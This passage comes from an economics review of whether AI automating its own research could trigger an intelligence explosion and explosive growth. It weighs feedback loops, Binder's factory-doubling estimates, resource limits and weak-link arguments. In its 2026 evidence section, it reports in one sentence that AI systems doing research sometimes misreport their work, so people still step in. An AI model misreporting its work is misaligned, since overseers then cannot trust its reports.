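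Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that algorithmic improvements have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so successive rounds could keep getting shorter. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. Both points are reasonable, but there is no direct evidence of how much time these methods could save. Training time seems more likely to limit the top speed of an explosion than to prevent one.

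### Smarter and more numerous

The equation for $r$ counts a better AI researcher as several ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (the amount of work a chip does on those tasks). Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion.

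If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Under the paper's main assumptions, unlimited AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, and AI that could do 90% would raise it about 370-fold. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks without supplying any more AI labor in total.

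The paper measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. It estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed one. The efficiency figure is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) divided by the growth rate of research staff (0.86).

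Both inputs are very uncertain. When the paper varied all the estimates at random within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. This figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges mostly reflect disagreement among sources and the model leaves out the chips that experiments need. The finding that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of cases is more reliable. The growth of running efficiency is therefore the measurement that would settle the matter, rather than longer time horizons, the most widely reported sign of AI progress. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

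### Loops through chips and money

If the software loop is too weak by itself, other loops could make up the difference. AI can also design better chips, and the income it earns can pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a growth model that includes these links through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in each research sector makes research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power.

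Two weak loops can be strong enough together. Suppose that making software 1% better raises the yearly amount of software progress by 0.6% and of chip progress by 0.5%, and that making chips 1% better does the reverse. Software alone would slow down in percentage terms, because its level rises by 1% and its yearly gain by only 0.6%. But if both get 1% better, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. (Burtsev finds the same effect among companies that learn from each other. The whole industry can have an intelligence explosion when no single company could.)

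In the full model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues express this condition in terms of money, saying that each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. They calculate that this condition would be met if AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final goods production, because chip technology has shown much weaker diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else lead to a singularity within six years.

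The 13% and six-year figures both depend on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With that elasticity, abundance in a few tasks can make up for scarcity in all the others. If AI does 5% of the tasks and becomes a million times more abundant, output doubles, and another millionfold increase doubles it again. With an elasticity of one half, output could never rise by more than about 5%, because the other 95% of tasks would limit it. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, and it uses past estimates of the returns to research.

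Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The remaining human tasks then shrink before they can hold back the rest. The result depends on the speed of automation, which nobody has measured across the economy. They note that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach its singularity. The model is best read as showing that partial automation could be enough, and the six-year figure is one illustration under favorable assumptions.

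### Evidence from 2026

AI already does a large part of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In August 2026, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work largely by itself, under only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. People still have to step in because the systems sometimes misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

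Capabilities are also growing faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that time horizons doubled about every six and a half months from 2019 to 2025, but about every four months from 2023 on. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. If that pace continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people several months, though Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest.

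AI's judgment about research is improving as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of AI research decisions made by Anthropic's models and by human researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models the company released in 2025.

But fast progress does not prove that the loop can sustain itself. Burtsev points out that money, chips and human effort can produce rapid progress even when the feedback is weak, and that strong feedback can start too slowly to notice. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, so some acceleration could come from the added chips alone.

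Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. In past data, each doubling of software efficiency added about 4.5 points to the index and required about a doubling of research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double what researchers can do, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

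In February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after that, and in a survey published in April 2026, the company's staff said AI had made them four times as productive. That figure is probably too high, and even a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have been about nine times as productive.

By this measure the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The estimate is rough and probably out of date. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase as AI takes over more of the research, and companies have released stronger models since the survey. Their figure for software progress, a threefold gain each year, comes from a 2024 study, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Research effort has also grown faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its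 research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If progress and effort both jumped, their ratio could have risen or fallen. AI companies could largely settle this by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labor, which they don't currently do.

### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics shows what can happen when AI gets good at research in a field with few of these bottlenecks. Mathematicians need no laboratories and few large experiments, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

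Quick checking also makes it easier to train AI for the work. Chan and colleagues explain that in mathematics and coding, models learn from whether their own attempts succeed, so they depend less on human examples. AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI solves long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields stays slow.

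The solved problems are strong evidence that AI can do original research in a field where it can check its answers. They are weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because mathematics benefited from advances in AI research, but the new theorems did not produce the next model. The solved problems also don't show whether results will keep coming faster or level off after AI has solved the problems within its reach.

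The number of results can also overstate the gain. If people need to understand a theorem before they can use it, the number of mathematicians with time to read becomes the bottleneck.

### What the wider economy would need

AI can check its own answers quickly in mathematics and software. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such narrow capabilities from the broad ones that most of the economy uses. In their model, the loop of AI improving AI needs only the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in hospitals, construction or management rose slowly, because data for those jobs are scarce and results take longer to judge. An intelligence explosion could then happen with little effect on economic output. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though it might produce a general method that quickly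 spreads the gains, such as AI that learns a new job from a few examples.

To affect the whole economy, AI would have to speed up research in fields such as biology, materials and energy. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in these fields is slower, noisier and more expensive than in software. A cell culture, for example, doesn't grow faster because AI designed the experiment. Companies would then have to turn the discoveries into products, which takes specialized materials, new supply chains and regulatory approval.

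Suppose the number of workers stays the same, the number of machines grows as fast as output, and a third of income goes to capital. By the growth formula given at the start, output can then grow by 30% a year only if total factor productivity rises by 20% a year. At a more ordinary 1% a year, a 20% rise takes about 18 years. Research alone would have to produce that rise every year, in farming and transport as well as in software. Less productivity growth is needed if AI and robots also do the work of production, because firms can then raise output by adding machines in place of workers.

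## Automating production

If machines could do every job in farms, factories and offices, an economy could grow quickly without further inventions. Today a delivery firm that buys a second truck also needs a second driver. A country that kept building trucks without getting more drivers would gain less and less from each additional truck, until all its investment went into replacing worn-out trucks. If the trucks drove themselves, and machines also built and repaired them, the country could keep growing by building more machines, because its investment would add labor as well as equipment.

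### A formula for full automation

Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is proportional to the stock of capital. Each year the economy makes $A$ units of output per unit of capital, saves a share $s$ of that output to build more capital, and loses a share $d$ of its capital to wear. Its growth rate is

$$g = sA - d$$

If an economy saves 25% of its output, and each year produces output worth a third of its capital and loses 5% of that capital to wear, it grows by 8.3% minus 5%, or about 3.3% a year. That is hardly faster than the world economy grows now. If a year's output equals the value of the capital, the economy grows by 20% a year at the same saving rate.

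An economy that still needed workers would do worse. If capital earned a third of income, the same 3.3% increase in capital would raise output by only 1.1%. Without new workers or technology, growth would fade to nothing as capital approached five times yearly output. Full automation removes that ceiling, but how fast the economy then grows depends on how much capital production takes and how much people save:

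| Yearly output per unit of capital | Saving 25% | Saving 50% | Saving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.3% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
| Two thirds | 11.7% | 28.3% | 61.7% |
| One | 20% | 45% | 95% |

Only three of the nine combinations pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and all three require people to save at least half of what the economy produces. Capital here includes the robots and computers that replace workers, so expensive robots would move an economy up the table, where growth is slower, and better technology would move it down. If $A$ started at one and rose by 2% a year, growth with 25% saving would climb from 20% to 30% in 17 years.

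Critics dispute the formula's assumption that capital never runs into diminishing returns. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects to forecasts built on such models. It also predicts an intelligence explosion, but with economic growth orders of magnitude slower than in those forecasts.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

Nobody can observe $A$ for an economy run by robots, but today's industry offers a starting point. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For aluminum smelting, for example, they include electricity, ore and machining. Binder combined these tables with figures on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

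A hypothetical factory worth $100 million makes $150 million of machinery a year. Materials and energy cost $80 million and replacing worn-out equipment costs $9 million, which leaves $61 million for building more factories. If this surplus were continuously reinvested, at the original factory and at every new one, the number of factories would double every 1.1 years.

Real industries need each other's products, so Binder looked for the mix of industries that could grow together fastest, using a method the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s. With American production methods of 2017, free labor and all output reinvested, the answer is also 61 cents of new capital a year for each dollar of existing capital. In this mix, construction makes up about 20% of output instead of today's 5%, and machinery 17% instead of 1%. Binder repeated the calculation for other rich countries,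 leaving out two with unreliable data, and got doubling times from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

The simple formula gives a similar answer. Binder puts the fixed assets of the United States at roughly $50 trillion, and the country produces about $29 trillion a year, so $A$ is about 0.58. If people reinvested all output and 5% of capital wore out each year, each dollar of capital would add a net 53 cents of capital a year. If they reinvested 25%, it would add less than 10 cents. The share that people reinvest therefore explains much of the gap between yearly doubling and slower but still fast growth.

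Binder then added the costs and delays that the first calculation left out. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time with factories run as today | Doubling time with factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, all output reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Doubled capital costs in mining and fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
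| Waits for equipment and buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Part of the output going to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The bottom row corresponds to growth of about 26% a year if factories run as they do today, which is below the 30% threshold, and about 38% if they run around the clock, which is above it. The comparison is loose because Binder measures physical output, not GDP. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account, Binder explains that prices would change too much for a conversion to GDP to be meaningful.

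The consumption row relies on a standard model of saving, which Binder doesn't fully trust in such unusual conditions. Military competition could raise saving, while attractive new products or fear of a catastrophe could lower it. Binder calculates that if people reinvested half of all output, the economy and the supply of consumer goods and services would both double every 20 months.

### Getting there from today's economy

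The doubling times in the table describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools and hardly any capable robots. Binder modeled the transition by letting a planner choose where to invest without reducing anyone's consumption. Machinery and metal production doubled within months because they started small. Energy, which every other industry needs, took about four years to double with factories running as they do today, and about two more to double again. With realistic construction delays and saving rates, and factories running around the clock, the first doubling took four to five years.

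In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an earlier Forethought study, Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. A worker with an AI instructor could do unfamiliar repairs, for example, and people who lost office jobs could move into manual work. They guess that better-instructed workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it and extra manual workers would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. By rougher methods than Binder's, they estimate that fully automated factories could then double in number about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. In the last stage they describe, machines that build with extremely small parts could double in number in days or weeks, but nobody has built such machines.

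Existing technology might allow faster growth than the table shows. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save labor, and they need offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments for their workers. If labor were nearly free, an older steel mill with 50 workers and less machinery could be a better model than a modern one with five. Binder calculates that removing the facilities for people, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner and reviving some older methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. This estimate is less certain than the original one because no one has run such an economy.

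### What could slow it down

Binder's central assumption is that AI can do all the work, including physical work. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because people have done skilled physical work with remote-controlled machines for decades. The hardware also looks affordable. A $30,000 robot working almost around the clock would do about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

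The computing power needed to replace a worker is much harder to estimate. Binder relies on an estimate of the brain's processing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 years. But the pessimistic end of the range is well above ten times, and Binder concedes in a discussion with readers that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth severely.

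Readers also objected that factories for the most advanced chips are hard to expand because they depend on a few suppliers of very complex equipment. Binder replied that chip production uses only a small share of all capital, so firms could make up for long delays by starting more factories at once, but admitted that the analysis might miss a bottleneck within a larger industry. Trammell and Korinek cite figures indicating that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. This is some evidence that production can expand quickly, but better designs supplied part of the increase, and chipmakers could draw on an economy many times their size for materials and workers.

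Construction time slows growth less than it might seem to. If a factory takes a year to build, its average component waits about six months before it is used, because builders install some parts at the start and others at the end. Binder's table assumes a six-month wait for buildings and a one-month wait for equipment. Even if buildings took four years to build and equipment waited six months, the economy would double in about a year and a half, provided people reinvested everything and ran factories around the clock.

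In its introduction to an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), Forethought describes yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. That is plausible if regulation only adds delays of this kind. However, the estimate of four to eight months assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely. Laws could also ban robots or limit the number of factories. Binder thinks such limits would fail in the long run because the countries or states that allowed the robots would become far richer and stronger than others, but input-output tables can't test this political prediction. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals little about how likely it is.

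Energy may slow growth more than the other inputs. Binder estimates that an economy running its factories around the clock would double in 0.9 years on today's mix of fuels, including the costs of robots and computers. Doubling would take 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar power and batteries. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is too little, so the true doubling time would be longer.

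### How large could the economy get?

Some resources limit how many times the economy can double, even if they barely slow the first few doublings. Oil would run short first. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the remaining oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Solar and nuclear power therefore affect how long growth can last as well as how fast it is.

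Copper has the tightest supply of the major metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the number of buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The average copper content of ore has already fallen from 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%, and in an economy ten times as large it would be about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper is mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminum, which conducts electricity less well but is far more plentiful.

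Mining is only about 1% of output today, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little at first. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed 20 times as much capital, Binder's doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to about 4 years. Most of that slowdown would come from oil and gas.

Trammell and Korinek work out what a fixed resource, which they call land, does to long-run growth. They assume that land keeps a constant share of income, as it would if its elasticity of substitution with machines and labor were one. Growth in the long run is then

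$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\bar\alpha}$$

where $g_A$ is the rate of technological progress and $1-\bar\alpha$ is land's share of income. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. With a land share of 5%, technological progress of 1% a year would support output growth of 20% a year. In today's economy, where capital earns about a third of income and workers most of the rest, the same progress supports only about 1.5%.

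Without technological progress, the shortage of land would slow growth gradually and eventually stop it. Suppose an automated economy saves 25% of its output, and initially grows by 20% a year with annual output equal to its capital stock. Once its capital had grown a thousandfold, its growth rate would have fallen to about 13%. Trammell and Korinek accept that machines may not always substitute for resources this easily. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, resources put a hard limit on output that only better technology can raise.

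Waste heat may limit energy use before energy supply does. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, currently about 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. If energy use from nuclear or fossil fuels rose a hundredfold, the heat alone would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, or roughly 3°C. Solar panels add less heat where they cover dark ground or sea, which would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

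*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that thermodynamic limits rule out explosive growth, because people use machines more as they become more efficient, so total energy use keeps rising. This is a good reason to expect an explosion to be short, but a weak reason to expect none. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about 156 years to increase a hundredfold. If it doubled every year, the same increase would take less than seven years, and after just over 12 years the economy would use as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface.

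### Research or production?

Trammell and Korinek concluded in their 2023 review that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth through both production and research. In their 2025 revision, they find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

Automating research alone may not cause a productivity explosion, because people must still put better technology to use. If production continues to require workers, their number also limits how many chips can be built to run automated researchers. Trammell and Korinek use a typical estimate that technology improves a third as fast as research effort grows. If the population grows 1% a year, automating research then raises long-run technology growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

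Growth could be much faster for a while. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. That much extra research might produce the robots needed to automate everything else. Returns to research in software and chips may also be high enough to keep the process going, as the last section described.

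Other obstacles are economic. Some knowledge comes only from making and using things, so researchers could run out of new information if production stayed slow. Firms may also lose the incentive to innovate. A company that spends a billion dollars on a better battery needs time to earn the money back, and it might not invest if a rival's AI could design an even better one within a month.

Once machines can do all the production, growth accelerates in Trammell and Korinek's models however quickly ideas get harder to find. The stock of machines multiplies even if nobody has a new idea, and some of those machines can do research. Trammell and Korinek also point out that full automation can happen without robots getting cheaper, because wages can rise past the cost of a robot. Suppose a robot that can replace any worker costs $1 million a year to run and wages start at $60,000. If wages grow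 by 2% a year, they will pass the cost of the robot after about 142 years, or sooner if robots get cheaper.

Many people in AI nevertheless expect AI to automate research first. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes this as the dominant view in San Francisco. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner predicts that AI far more capable than people would soon solve robotics and that an industrial explosion would follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that automated research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

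In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI that could do any job would create most of its value outside research. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about half of that growth to workers having more capital, and only 0.4 percentage points to private and public research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

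These figures probably understate research's contribution to growth. Firms buy much of their new equipment because inventions made it worthwhile, so some of the growth credited to capital began with research. In the standard growth model, with 60% of income going to workers, 0.4 points of research-driven TFP growth eventually adds about 0.67 points to the growth of output per worker. Research would then account for about a third of the total instead of a fifth. The historical record is also a poor guide to the effects of a hundredfold increase in research. Erdil and Barnett themselves accept that automating research alone could add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

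Their argument about timing is separate from their argument about value. They think that AI able to do all of a researcher's work could also do most other jobs, because research takes much more than reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 typical tasks of medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The rest included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

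Events since then have partly contradicted them, because AI already does original research in mathematics and AI while most ordinary jobs still exist. But both fields are mostly digital, and medical research still needs people in the laboratory. Research may be the first work AI automates in some fields and the last in others.

A productivity explosion could happen whether AI automates research or ordinary jobs first. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to eventually double every year or two. The order matters more for how much warning people get. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to disrupt ordinary jobs before growth takes off. Trammell and Korinek warn that if research is automated first, economic statistics might show almost nothing until the change is under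 way.

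## Tasks that improve slowly

In the models of the last section, growth accelerates once machines can do every job, but it may barely change if they can do nearly every job but not all. Economists who doubt that AI will cause an explosion rely mostly on this difference, which is their best argument.

### Weak links

A weak link is an essential production task that limits total output when it improves slowly. Michael Kremer built his O-ring theory of production on this idea in 1993. It is named after the rubber seals that stiffened in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

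Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) applies the idea to AI. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen nearly as much. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year since then. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a discussion of Jones's essay, suggests that all the great inventions of the past 150 years may have been necessary just to keep growth at that rate.

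Farming is an older example. Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Such progress made food cheap, and farming shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Doubling farm productivity again would therefore add very little to total output.

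### Why spending moves to the slow tasks

When some industries improve quickly and others slowly, the products of the fast ones become cheaper and the slow ones take up a growing share of spending. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services. Productivity grows by 20% a year in manufacturing and not at all in services. Overall productivity growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at about 10%. But few people want many refrigerators, even cheap ones, so goods take a smaller share of spending as their price falls. After 25 years, goods will be about a hundred times cheaper relative to services. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is one half, goods will then take only 9% of spending, and overall growth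 will have fallen below 2%, even though manufacturing productivity is still growing by 20% a year.

Computers have followed this path since the 1990s. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of US business income paid to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

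Some services, such as massage, may never speed up much, because the time is part of what people pay for. New products can offset the slowdown in growth for a while. If AI invented a treatment that added healthy decades to people's lives, spending would move toward it, and growth could stay high until that treatment became cheap too.

### How much free tasks are worth

Economists usually put numbers on weak links with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$:

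$$Y = \left(\sum_i a_i X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $X_i$ is how much of task $i$ gets done and $a_i$ is the task's weight, with all the weights adding up to one. If the elasticity is one half, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \sum_i \frac{a_i}{X_i}$$

Suppose a restaurant has two tasks with equal weights, cooking and serving, and starts with one unit of each, so that output is also one. If the cooks become ten times as productive, $1/Y$ falls to 0.05 + 0.5, and output rises to about 1.8. Infinitely productive cooks would raise it only to 2, because the waiters can't handle more. The same arithmetic applies to a journey that takes equal time by train and on foot, where an infinitely fast train would only halve the total travel time.

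If tasks that make up a share $s$ of all costs become free and other inputs stay fixed, output is multiplied by $1/(1-s)$. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinite free software would make the country about 2% richer.

This calculation assumes that the people and machines that used to do the free tasks sit idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, those tasks would get $1/(1-s)$ times as many inputs, and the total gain would be the square of the first figure.

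| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if other inputs stay put | Output if freed inputs move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 33% | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. If other inputs stay fixed, automating the first half of the economy only doubles output, but going from 90% to 99% automated multiplies it by ten. Output becomes infinite only when people have no tasks left to do.

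The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. If half of the economy became free and other inputs did not change, output would rise by 19% with an elasticity of 0.2, double with 0.5 and quadruple with two thirds. This explains why economists give such different answers to what sounds like the same question. Conversable Economist cites a gain of 19% from Charles Jones's essay. Benjamin Jones put the gain at 50% in the review, and Davidson replied that output would quadruple, using an elasticity of two thirds.

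The lowest of these figures apply when the freed workers have not yet found other work. If they move to the other half of the work, output rises about 2.4-fold even with an elasticity of 0.2. It at least doubles however low the elasticity is, because that half then has twice as many inputs. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, though, so the lower figures may be a fair guide to the first few years.

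### Approaching full automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model complete and nearly complete automation. If machines produce all goods and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. If machines do all the research, income becomes infinite within a finite time, even if people still produce the goods.

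The result for research assumes that existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find ($\varphi$ above zero). If $\varphi$ is −2.1, the estimate quoted earlier, automated research alone doesn't lead to a singularity in this model.

Growth can stay steady even when almost all tasks are automated. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Growth settles at a constant rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero. Their work is scarce and essential, so it stays expensive as machine output gets cheaper.

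If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, growth can explode only if machines take over every task. Davidson and colleagues' model sets the elasticity to exactly one, so automating a large enough fraction of tasks is sufficient. Anyone who believes that weak links strongly limit output will therefore reject their 13% threshold.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They used productivity data for the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and separate data for agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software.

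No official statistics record how many tasks machines do, so researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as attaching tires in car making, and estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over a little under 2% of the tasks still done by people.

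Replacing a person with a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine gets better at the task when the person would not have. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's college graduates, without computers, would write much better essays than graduates did in 1950. They estimate that the productivity of machines at the tasks they do grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at the tasks people do.

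They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no more tasks. The economy would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. Machines would have kept doing the same third of the tasks, and their share of income would have fallen almost to zero as their output became cheap.

The 87% figure assumes an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. With 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, which means productivity would have declined. The estimated speed of automation, which comes from ChatGPT, is a bigger weakness. If machines took over tasks at half that speed, their estimated lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the finding largely disappears.

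The figures have also changed between drafts. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the pair gave in February, Balsinde attributes only about half of past growth to automation.

If the finding is right, it supports part of each side's case. Improving machines at tasks they already do adds little, as the skeptics argue. But most growth since 1950 has come from giving machines new tasks, so AI that did this much faster could raise growth a great deal.

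### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which the economy spends part of its output on research. The research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, so growth accelerates.

In the first simulation, machines improve at the rate seen in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. Growth later explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it falls toward 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

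In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These figures are from March 2026. In slides from May, Charles Jones raised the 2.5% in the first simulation to 2.6%, and growth by 2040 in the second from about 10% to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which discusses a later draft, also gives 13% for 2040, with an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3.

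Even the first simulation is close to an explosion. In the March version, when the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, long-run growth is

$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth and $\Phi$ is the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. Jones and Tonetti calculate a value of 0.95 for private business. With population growth of 1% a year, income would eventually grow by 19% a year. If the feedback were about 5% stronger, $\Phi$ would reach one and growth would explode. In the computer simulation $\Phi$ is about 2. The inputs are much too uncertain to tell 0.95 from one, so the model is better evidence that acceleration would be slow than that it would stop short of an explosion. Charles Jones's slides similarly conclude that growth could explode, but slowly.

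Weak links may not delay the dangers of AI as they delay its effect on growth. Breaking one link can stop a whole chain, and Charles Jones warns that someone could use AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack would be possible long before AI had raised growth much.

### Weak links in research

Some services can't be improved just by adding more machines. Self-driving cars save the driver's labor, but they don't get passengers home sooner, and too many of them would make traffic worse. Benjamin Jones uses this example to argue that removing many bottlenecks requires an invention, such as a much faster way to travel. AI would then have to speed up research, which has bottlenecks too.

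Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among its tasks, with an elasticity of one half. Money can move between tasks, so the squared gains in the earlier table apply. About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If all of them became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But that third includes buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI could do only half of this non-labor work, even infinitely capable AI would make research just 1.44 times as fast.

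AI can bring much larger gains by taking over the researchers' own tasks. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of those tasks, research would go four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would go 225 times as fast. These are upper limits, because they assume that telescopes and laboratory equipment become infinitely productive too. Even infinitely productive machines would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to make research ten times as fast. If machines took over 80%, they would only need to be ten times as productive as today's machines to achieve the same speed-up.

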